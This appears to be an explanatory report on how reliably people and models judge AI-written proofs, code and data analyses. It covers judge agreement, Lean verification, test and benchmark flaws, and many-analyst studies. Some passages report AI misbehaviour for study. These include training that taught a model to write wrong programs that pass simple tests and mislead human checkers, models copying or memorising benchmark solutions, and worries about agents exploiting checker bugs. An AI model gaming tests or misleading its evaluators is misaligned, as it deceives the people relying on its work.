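Dekoninck and colleagues use the agreement rate to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. Suppose each judge errs on a share *p* of the proofs, and one judge's errors don't depend on the other's. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

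0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²

This simplifies to *p*² − *p* + 0.048 = 0, whose solutions are about 5% and 95%. Both error rates would produce the same level of agreement, but olympiad veterans are very unlikely to be wrong 95% of the time, so the estimate is 5%.

It is too low if the judges tend to miss the same errors. Two pass-or-fail verdicts differ only when exactly one judge is wrong. Let *b* be the share of proofs that both judges get wrong. Each judge is then the only one in error on a share *p* − *b*, so they disagree on 2(*p* − *b*) of the proofs. The judges disagreed on 9.6%, which gives

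*p* = 4.8% + *b*

The agreement rate contains no information about *b*. Assuming independence amounts to assuming that *b* is *p*², or about 0.3%.

| Proofs that both judges get wrong | Error rate of each judge | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (independent errors) | 5.1% | 90.4% |
| 2% | 6.8% | 90.4% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 90.4% |
| 10% | 14.8% | 90.4% |

Two judges' errors are unlikely to be independent, because some gaps in a proof are much harder to see than others. After the first few hundred proofs, the judges could also see a list of possible problems that OpenAI's o4-mini had drawn up for each proof, without a verdict. They said this made them faster and more accurate, but if the list left out a subtle gap, both judges may have been more likely to miss it. Dekoninck and colleagues checked whether the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts more often once they had the lists, and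 found no significant change. This suggests that the lists didn't make judges defer to the model, but two judges with the same list could still miss the same errors.

The 5% is also an average over correct and flawed proofs, and the rate at which judges accept flawed proofs is probably higher. On average, in 4.8% of cases a given judge failed a proof and the other passed it. Since judges failed about 57% of all proofs, a second judge would pass about 8% of the proofs in which the first had found a flaw. Flaws that both missed would raise the rate further.

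### Points instead of pass or fail

Olympiad graders give each solution between 0 and 7 points, and it is harder to agree on these scores. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors that should lower the score by a set number of points. Two expert graders marked the resulting 48 solutions. They gave the same score to 58% of them and were within one point of each other on 85%. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.76.

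Ospanov and colleagues adapted a procedure that ends with a check by non-experts, but omitted that check because proofs are so specialised. The non-experts in Palod and colleagues' study accepted about half of the wrong answers to entrance-exam problems, and a missing step in an olympiad proof is probably harder to notice.

### Models as graders of proofs

By 2025, models were nearly as good as people at judging whether a proof should pass or fail. GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, and on 90.8% when it judged each proof five times and the majority decided. A second human would agree with the first about as often. GPT-5's accuracy may differ from these figures because the human verdicts contain errors too.

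Giving the models the official solution made no significant difference. A correct proof can take a completely different route, so an official solution doesn't work like an answer key.

Models did worse when they had to award points. In Ospanov and colleagues' study, no model reached a weighted kappa of 0.70 with the experts' scores, even when given an official solution and a marking scheme. Without either, the best model reached 0.53. The study is small, relies on planted errors and does not include the strongest models of late 2026.

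Reliable grading depends heavily on the marking scheme, as MathArena found with the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the first version from several sample solutions, and for some problems it was so rigid that it ruled out small variations on a valid approach. The MathArena team rewrote most of it by hand, but still found that small wording problems misled the model graders and caused much of their disagreement with human graders.

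The graders were also too generous. The team used a jury of three models and took the lowest score when the three scores were close. When they weren't, each model saw all three evaluations and graded again, and the team took the lowest new score. The table gives each model's total as a percentage of the available points.

| Who wrote the proofs | Final score after human review | Jury | GPT-5.4 alone | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone |
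|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

All three graders were accurate about the best proofs, but two of them overrated the weaker ones. Gemini's scores shrank the gap between the best and worst models from 48 points to 29. A generous grader is therefore least reliable on proofs with the most errors. The jury's scores matched the human scores almost perfectly, but this is weaker evidence of the jury's accuracy than it seems, because the human reviewers read the jury's explanations while they worked. On the two geometry problems, where proofs often ran to pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the jury had found every relevant error.

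Errors in individual grades matter less when the aim is to compare models. Luong and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro an official solution and grading guidelines for each of 60 problems, then compared its grades for 14 models' proofs with experts' grades. The models' average scores from Gemini correlated with those from the experts at 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones. On individual proofs, Gemini sometimes missed large logical errors or marked down correct but unusual solutions, so Luong and colleagues recommend that people check any single grade that matters. In a separate test, models sorted proofs into four grades without an official solution, and the best model got 54% right, where guessing would give about 25%.

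Requiring several models to agree makes a pass more trustworthy but also means rejecting more good solutions. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three cheap models judge 1,000 olympiad solutions, with the official solutions for reference. When two approvals were enough to pass, the false acceptance rate works out to about 16%, and the judges rejected 9% of the good solutions. Requiring all three to approve cut false acceptances to about 7% but raised rejections of good solutions to 22%. Even then, human graders had failed about one in seven of the solutions that passed.

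### Models that report their own failures

Someone with no answer key, grader or training can still check whether the output states that the model couldn't solve the problem, but in 2025 this was of little use. Of more than 1,700 wrong solutions in the Open Proof Corpus, only 114 included such a statement, and o3 wrote 109 of those.

MathArena now tests this with its BrokenArXiv benchmark, prompting models to try to prove statements that recent research has shown to be false. Since any claimed proof must be wrong, the judge only has to work out what the model claims, not check the mathematics. A model judge agreed with a person on 95 of 100 responses, and three of the five disagreements turned out to be the person's mistake.

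None of the 168 responses from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to the August 2026 edition claimed a proof; 77 called the statement false, and the other 91 reported that the model couldn't prove it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 40% on the October edition, while a model that always declined to give a proof would have scored 67%. A claimed proof is therefore more reliable from some models than from others, and a user would need results like these to know which. The test covers only false statements, so it doesn't show how often a model presents a flawed proof of a true statement as correct.

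### What Lean checks

Even the best experts can fail to settle whether a written proof is correct. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts several cases. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, with some 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain of it but couldn't check all the computations. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the *abc* conjecture, a problem in number theory, passed review and appeared in a journal in 2021, although two leading mathematicians had reported a serious gap in it three years earlier. Most of the field still doesn't accept it.

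Hales responded by leading a project, completed in 2014, to turn the Kepler proof into a formal one. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking. It accepts a step only if the rules allow it, regardless of how plausible the step looks or who wrote it.

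Formalising a proof in Lean can help people who are not mathematicians find errors in it. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, wrote a long paper claiming to prove that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers, a well-known open problem. A reviewer for a number theory journal declined to look for the error that such papers almost always contain, and suggested formalising the argument in Lean. Fukui had never used Lean, but spent several months formalising the argument with AI agents, which wrote most of the code. The last step required a claim that the paper had passed over, and Fukui could then see that the paper had not proved it.

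### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with the company's model Claude, and it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Nobody could have refereed it in the usual way, but the next day Lean's community certified it as correct. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) list the four things they had established:

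1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

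Only the first of these requires mathematical expertise, and experts had already supplied it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported a formal statement of the hypothesis before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. The other three require a computer and some skill with software.

These checks still require care. A Lean file can declare an axiom, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof, so a dishonest or careless author could assume what the file was meant to prove. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland therefore listed every axiom that the main theorems depend on and found only Lean's three standard ones (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

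The kernel could also contain a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in 2026 in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent would exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, though Breitner hasn't seen an agent do so without being told to. Using several checkers helps because they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof of its correctness.

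### Does the formal statement say what the theorem says?

Most theorems have no formal statement in a library, so someone has to write one, and small differences in wording can change its meaning. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. A statement that overlooks this could be easy to prove and have little to do with the intended theorem. Lean's kernel would still accept the proof, because it checks only whether the proof establishes the statement as written.

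The phrase "checked in Lean" can also refer to less than a reader expects. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. But in a passage of the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's lesser results.

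A non-expert who saw a paper with Lean code that compiled could easily have assumed that the code covered every main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed this. To find out, they would have needed to read both the theorem and the code. For MathArena's Lean benchmark, models write the formal statements, and a researcher with Lean experience compares each one with the claim in the original paper.

### Whether anyone understands the proof

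The certificate for the Riemann hypothesis shows that it is true but doesn't explain why. Alpöge hadn't yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument, and released only the code because a written version would have been enormous and unreadable. In *Human skepticism and formal verification*, a 2026 post on the site Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has checked but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman doesn't claim to know that such a result is true without having studied the argument and been convinced by it.

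Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Hales values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability, which formal proofs strengthen. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving famous problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. On that view, a proof that nobody can follow has not yet achieved most of its purpose, even if it is certainly correct.

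No program can settle whether a proof gives people understanding, so mathematicians still have to judge that. Within five days of the release, a rewrite had cut the proof to about 113,000 lines, and explanations for human readers began to appear. One is a 265-page guide that reduces the central inequality to 13 assumptions. A number theorist can judge whether the guide makes the argument clear, but has to look elsewhere for proofs of those assumptions.

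## Programming: judging code by reading, running and testing it

Most people who ask for a program don't need to understand it, as long as it works. They can also try it out, unlike a proof. How much a judge can learn depends on whether they only read the code, run it, watch the finished program or have a good set of tests.

Professional developers most often check AI-written code by running it. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) asked 116 developers in Bangladesh how they check such code. About 73% ran it and looked at the output, 66% traced the logic in their heads, and only 27% used unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code gives the expected results. All but one had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug.

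### Reading the code

Reading a whole program takes a long time, so some researchers have suggested that people instead review a short statement of what the program should do. One kind of statement is an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if some condition is false. For example, an assertion might require that a delivery date never falls before the order date. If a model writes the assertions, a person only has to confirm that they are right, and the computer can then check the program against them.

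In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested how well 86 people who knew Python, two thirds of them professional developers, could judge whether assertions about code were correct. They used 26 short functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Participants saw a function, a description of its purpose and one of its assertions, and decided whether the assertion was correct, assuming that the function itself was correct.

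They recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but wrongly accepted 51% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they judged it correctly. Those who wrongly accepted an incorrect assertion took 97 seconds on average, while those who caught the error took 123.

One of the functions takes a list of numbers and a threshold. It should return True if any two numbers in the list are closer together than the threshold, and False otherwise. With the variables renamed, a model's assertion for it was:

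```
assert not result or any(
    abs(a - b) < threshold
    for a in numbers for b in numbers if a != b
)
```

In words, either the function returned False, or the list contains two different numbers whose difference is below the threshold. This looks reasonable, but it has two errors:

- It checks nothing when the function returns False. If the list is 1.0 and 1.2 and the threshold is 0.5, the right answer is True. A faulty function that returned False would still pass, because "not result" is then true and that alone satisfies the assertion.
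- The condition "a != b" compares the numbers' values when it should compare their positions in the list. If the list is 2.0 and 2.0, the numbers are zero apart, so the right answer is again True. But the assertion skips this pair because the values are equal, finds no other pair, and raises an error although the function is right.

The first error makes the assertion incomplete, and the second makes it incorrect. Of the people who saw this function's incorrect assertion, 17.6% recognised it as wrong, while 76.9% of those who saw the correct one accepted it. For a function that matches brackets, the pattern was reversed, and most people rejected the correct assertion. Only about 14 people judged each assertion on average, so figures for single functions are rough.

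Some of the assertions came with a comment explaining them in plain English. Contrary to Kaufman and Murali's expectation, the comments didn't help on average, even when they described the assertion exactly. People who saw a comment that left out one of the assertion's conditions were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for people who saw no comment, and they were more confident.

In a follow-up study, ten programmers thought aloud as they judged five assertions each. They often compared the description with the assertion part by part, which makes a missing requirement easy to spot. They looked for a counterexample mainly when they already suspected an error. They may therefore never suspect an assertion that includes every requirement but gets one slightly wrong.

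Half of the assertions in the experiment were wrong, probably far more than a current model would get wrong on functions this simple. The results are therefore a poor guide to how many errors people miss in practice, but people who rarely see errors may be even less alert to them.

Experience didn't predict accuracy in the experiment, but it may affect how willing people are to check. In Latif and colleagues' survey, about half of the developers with at least eight years' experience said they read every line of AI-written code thoroughly before running it, compared with 10% to 13% of those with less. Developers who read more carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs. Both findings are self-reported, and careful readers may also be more careful in other ways.

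### Running the code

Running a program reveals an error only if the input triggers it and the judge notices that the output is wrong. In Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues' *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), 17 programmers looked at five AI-written programs meant to find the most common pair of letters in a text. None of the five handled ties correctly, which required returning the pair that came first alphabetically.

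Eight of the participants used an editor that displayed the program's intermediate values as it ran, and none of them accepted a wrong program. Three of the nine who had to run the programs themselves accepted one. One of the three never ran the code. The other two ran one program on the example they had been given but didn't notice that the example contained a tie. One of them had also trusted a comment in the code that said the program settled ties alphabetically. The groups were so small that the difference could be chance, but the mistakes show that someone can run a program on an input that exposes a bug and still miss it.

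### Training a model on simple checks

If a judge's tests are predictable, training can produce programs that pass them without being correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with ten computer science or electronic engineering students experienced in Python. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of.) In a pilot, the students wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs. Wen and colleagues imitated this in training by rewarding a model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. Problems had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all.

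The students then judged programs the model had written before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct judgments.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Students' verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that students accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Students approved 14 percentage points more of the programs after training, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct.

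The reward explains much of this. Suppose a delivery-date function is right for an order placed on an ordinary Tuesday but wrong for one placed on 29 February. If the two simplest tests use ordinary Tuesdays, the function earns the full reward, and training does nothing to correct the 29 February error. Training can therefore leave the errors that are hardest to catch, as Bowkis and colleagues argue. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote. Afterwards, some passed all three to five of a student's tests, which the model had never seen.

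The wrong programs also became harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that break up a long program. It isn't clear why, since the reward didn't depend on readability, but the harder code made students rely more on their tests. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tested them slightly more, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on all the tests instead, it wrote more correct programs and its wrong ones misled people far less often.

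The model had only 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and the study used just ten judges. Nine of the ten made more mistakes after the training, but the overall increase was barely statistically significant. A developer could also reward a model for passing many more than two tests.

More recent work supports parts of the argument. Kaufman and Murali's participants accepted 51% of the incorrect assertions although nobody had trained a model to pass their checks, so human checks can be this weak even without such training. Studies described below show that larger test sets also have gaps. But those studies don't compare a model before and after training, so they can't show how large the effect would be for a current model.

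### Watching the finished program

On Arena, people who vote on code usually have to judge it by reading. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a version, *BigCodeArena*, that runs both models' programs and shows them side by side, so users can click through a website or play a game before they vote. Both programs appear at the same time so that users don't favour the faster model. In five months the site collected more than 14,000 conversations, of which 4,731 had at least two rounds of requests, a program that ran and a vote.

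To check the votes, two programmers with more than five years' experience judged 470 of these sessions again without seeing the original verdicts. They ran every program and had up to ten minutes for each comparison.

| Judges compared | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Users and expert 1 | 80.4% | 0.61 |
| Users and expert 2 | 86.0% | 0.72 |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 83.2% | 0.67 |

The experts agreed with users about as often as they agreed with each other, and far more often than they would have by chance. In Chiang and colleagues' similar check of Arena's votes, chance could explain much of the agreement. Seeing the programs run may explain the difference, but the two checks used different tasks, and Zhuo and colleagues didn't test how often people agreed when they could only read the code. They attribute most of the remaining disagreement to cases where both programs worked but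 handled inputs, error messages or the user's next step differently.

The result is weaker evidence about non-experts than it seems. Zhuo and colleagues advertised the site in open-source programming communities and recruited 15 volunteers, most with at least three years of Python experience, to add more votes. Many of the "users" were therefore programmers. The requests were also suited to judging by eye, since more than 60% were for websites, games, diagrams or artistic programs.

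Seeing the results of running the code also helped most model judges, although it made one much worse. GPT-4o matched the users' vote 54.6% of the time when it saw only the code, and 63.8% when it also saw results such as screenshots and error messages. The best model reached 66.2%. These judges saw only a program's opening screen and couldn't click on anything, which may partly explain why they did worse than the two experts.

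Users and experts may also agree because they all miss what the screen doesn't show. In 72% of the 5,557 sessions that Zhuo and colleagues analysed, people used the programs for 30 seconds or less, which is long enough to see that a page loads and a button works.

Developers in Latif and colleagues' study gave examples of faults that didn't cause a crash and got through a quick demonstration. In one case, an AI's fix silently switched off input validation, the part of a program that rejects unacceptable entries. A shop's order form with this fault would look normal until someone entered a negative quantity or malicious text. In another case, the AI had installed out-of-date versions of other people's code, which can break the program later.

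Developers also learn little about how hard a program will be to change by checking that it works on screen. Latif and colleagues watched 14 developers build an application with AI and then asked them to explain, fix or alter part of it. Those who had written the important code themselves went straight to the right file, but two who had checked their work almost entirely on screen couldn't find it.

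### What passing a unit test shows

When a program passes a unit test, this shows that it gave the expected result for one particular input. How much a whole set of tests shows depends on which inputs its author chose. A delivery-date function that goes wrong only for orders placed on 29 February fails on one day in 1,461. If 34 tests used random order dates, the chance that the function would pass them all is

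(1 − 1/1,461)³⁴ ≈ 98%

A single test for 29 February would catch the error every time, but somebody has to think of it.

Tests can also reject programs that work. SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, contains 500 problems that users or developers of open-source Python projects reported and someone later fixed. A model gets the report and the project's code. Its solution passes if it satisfies hidden tests of the original repair and doesn't break anything that worked before. Three engineers reviewed each problem before it entered the benchmark.

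OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over details that didn't matter. One set required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned.
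- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that nobody had asked for. One description covered a single fault, but the tests came from a repair that had dealt with three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

OpenAI picked problems that were hard for its model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the 500, and it didn't check the problems it hadn't picked.

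A model can also pass because it remembers the answer. The projects and their repairs are public, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one case, its reasoning drew on the project's release notes to work out a requirement that was in the tests but not in the description.

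OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public problems are broken. AI agents with a human supervisor judged 200 problems to be broken, while engineers who reviewed the same suspicious cases judged 249 to be. The two groups differed most over tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which the engineers considered the main flaw in 9.4% of the problems and the agents in 4.1%.

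The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If only about 70% of its problems are sound, these models must be passing some of the broken ones. Lax tests could explain this, and so could copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' own histories.

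### What maintainers would accept

The people who maintain a software project decide whether to add a proposed change to its code, and they look for more than a pass. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written solutions without being told who or what had written them. (METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.)

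The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that had passed the tests. On average, models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

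Some of the rejected solutions didn't fix the problem properly or broke other parts of the project, so the tests had missed real faults. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Whether those count as wrong depends on what the code is for. A style that annoys the next programmer matters a great deal in a library that thousands of people use, but hardly at all in a script run only once.

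Maintainers aren't a perfect standard either, since they rejected about a third of the human solutions their own projects had adopted. They gave those solutions an average of 90% for progress towards an acceptable change, which suggests that their objections were mostly to finishing touches. They also worked without their usual automatic checks, and some of the problems were years old.

METR found little sign that the tests rejected good work. Maintainers reviewed 31 solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid solution to only one of the problems. This finding and OpenAI's audit can both be right, because a solution to a problem with faulty tests can still be wrong. OpenAI examined whether the tests could reject a correct solution, concentrating on problems that a strong model kept failing, while METR checked whether particular failed solutions were correct.

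The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and maintainers may prefer code from later models. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of producing acceptable work.

### What a non-expert can judge

People who can't program now use AI to write software, and they are often the only ones who judge it. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals who make software this way. The three groups had similar opinions of the code's strengths and weaknesses but differed in how often they checked it. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, while the only people who said they never check it were non-developers.

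A non-expert can still judge some parts of a program's quality well:

| Question | Can a non-expert judge it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work in everyday cases? | Yes | They can try cases where they know the right result |
| Is it pleasant and easy to use? | Yes | They are the person it has to suit |
| Does it handle unusual cases? | Partly | They know the odd cases in their own work, but not those that arise from how the code is written |
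| Is it secure? | Very little | A missing safeguard usually changes nothing on the screen |
| Will it be easy to change later? | No | That depends on code they can't read |

A little effort helps a non-expert most with unusual cases. The shop owner can list orders that have caused trouble before, such as one placed just before a public holiday or one going to an island with a weekly ferry, and write down the correct delivery date for each. A programmer or a model can then turn the list into tests. The owner doesn't need to read code to confirm that an order placed on 28 February should arrive on 3 March. A general rule about all orders, by contrast, could hide the kind of mistake that misled Kaufman and Murali's programmers.

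It is worth keeping some of the examples from the model until the program is finished, because a model that has seen them all can write a program that gets every one right and still fails on the next order.

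## Data analysis: work that runs but may mislead

The shop owner can list orders whose delivery dates they already know, but they don't know why sales fell in March, which is what they want the analysis to find out. A sales analysis program can therefore run without an error, get every sum right and still lead the owner to the wrong conclusion.

Suppose the shop sold £50,000 of goods in February, £46,000 in March and £44,000 in March of the previous year. Sales fell by 8% from February, or by 17% per day, since March is three days longer. But they rose by about 5% compared with the previous March. Anyone with a calculator can check these figures, but choosing between them takes judgement and some knowledge of the shop, such as whether sales always drop after Valentine's Day. The analyst also has to decide what to do about returned orders and which possible causes to test.

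Some choices are mistakes. *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that work with data, describes an agent that left out two of the data sources it needed. It analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838, so nearly a quarter were missing and its later results were unsound. By contrast, a competent analyst could defend choosing either February or the previous March. A judge has to tell mistakes from defensible choices, even though the output often looks the same.

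### Many teams, one dataset

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Of the 161 researchers, 83% had taught data analysis. The teams' estimates ranged from a large negative effect to a large positive one, and their recorded analysis choices explained very little of the variation.

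A reply by Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, gives the breakdown. About 25% of the estimates were negative and statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce an effect so large. Another 17% were positive and significant, and 58% weren't significant. Suppose a benchmark took one of these estimates as its answer key and passed any other estimate in the same category. Two estimates picked at random would match

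0.25² + 0.58² + 0.17² ≈ 43%

of the time, so on average the key would fail more than half of the experts' work.

Mathur and colleagues object that the results differed less than these categories suggest. On a standardised scale, 90% of the estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037, very close to no effect. A key that accepted anything in that range would pass 90% of them. Both keys are reasonable, but they would give opposite impressions of the same teams. A single answer also doesn't show how much the result depends on the analyst's choices, which anyone acting on it would want to know.

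Vague questions cause some of the disagreement. In an earlier study, 29 teams examined whether football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players; 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't. Sociologists who revisited the football study found four different readings of its question, according to *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a similar exercise in epidemiology.

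Researchers may also have chosen unusually contentious questions for these studies. To get a more typical picture, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts test it again on the original data. Of the 504 new analyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. But only 34% of the estimated effect sizes were close to the original. All the analysts confirmed the original claim in 34 of the 100 studies.

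Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise higher were no more likely to match the original results. Most rated themselves highly, so the comparison is weak, but it gives no reason to think a better-qualified analyst could settle which result is right. Aczel and colleagues also gave the analysts the published studies, which may have influenced some of them to reach the original result.

### When AI models do the analysis

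AI models make this kind of study easy to repeat. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had four models analyse three datasets, including the football one, almost 5,000 times. A model judge then read the full record of each run, including the code, and rejected runs with invented results or invalid methods. About 67% passed. Even among these, some analyses supported the hypothesis and others didn't, and on one dataset the estimated effects went in opposite directions. The researchers had specified exactly which quantity to estimate, so different readings of the question can't explain much of this variation.

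The instructions also influenced the conclusions. Bertran and colleagues told some models that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to hunt for a result that supported it. The encouraged models supported it 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset. The judge rejected 57% of their runs and 21% of the other group's, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Calling the hypothesis plausible made much less difference. A shop owner who mentions the roadworks may therefore do little harm, but one who asks for evidence that the roadworks caused the fall is more likely to get it, even if the roadworks weren't the cause.

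The owner could ask for the analysis several times in separate conversations. If the conclusion changes, no single version is very trustworthy. If it stays the same, the models may still all miss the same problem. Varying a fixed list of choices doesn't solve this either. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of 1,120 items recovered from Bertran and colleagues' runs were not on the list they had used, and that one unlisted decision changed a conclusion.

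### What business users notice

The shop owner will probably read a description of the analysis and never see the code. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested how well people in this position can find flaws. They recruited ten marketing and sales professionals who used marketing data at least monthly but had no professional experience of programming or data science. Each read eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data for a hypothetical television company.

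Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, wrote the code and then explained its methods and results in plain language. Virk and Liu corrected any explanations that didn't accurately describe the code. Participants had to restate each method in their own words and list its shortcomings. Every task included a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8.

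Every analysis had at least one flaw. The table lists one flaw per task and the kind of knowledge that Virk and Liu thought could reveal it.

| Task | Flaw | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Add variables that help predict sales | None for the delayed effect of marketing | Technical or marketing knowledge |
| Choose the best model for predicting sales | Measured accuracy with a number that is hard to interpret | Technical knowledge or general critical thinking |
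| Find the settings that maximise sales | Adjusted a competitor's online advertising | Marketing knowledge |
| Find the gain from the best price between $800 and $1,200 | Tested only $1,000 | Technical knowledge or general critical thinking |
| Explain why similar marketing led to different sales | Blamed outside factors without discussing any, such as holidays | Technical or marketing knowledge |
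| Find what drives growth over several weeks | Ignored the effect of earlier weeks' marketing | Technical knowledge |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | Ignored holidays | Marketing knowledge |
| Estimate the effect of promotions | Ignored diminishing returns | Technical or marketing knowledge |

Participants found many real flaws, including technical ones, but they caught none consistently, and everyone missed some that could have led to a bad decision. They noticed explicit errors more often than omissions. Nobody named any of the variables missing from the first analysis, and most overlooked the missing holidays, although holidays are familiar to anyone in marketing. Some also objected to parts that were correct. One manager wanted more data for testing the model than for building it, the reverse of normal practice.

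In the pricing task, an analysis can run and get every calculation right but still fail to answer the question. Suppose average weekly sales are $100,000, and the model predicts $105,000 at a price of $1,000 but $120,000 at $900. An analysis that tests only $1,000 will report a gain of $5,000, when the best price would bring a gain of at least $20,000. A reader can catch the flaw just by noticing that the request mentions a range of prices and the analysis tests only one, but five of the ten participants missed it.

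Virk and Liu suspected that the AI's decisions were hard to see in a block of text, or that readers couldn't think of alternatives. They recruited another 18 professionals and gave them new analyses, set out in steps. For half of the tasks, each step also came with two alternatives, such as a different measure of accuracy. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps caught the pricing flaw, compared with four of the nine who also saw the alternatives.

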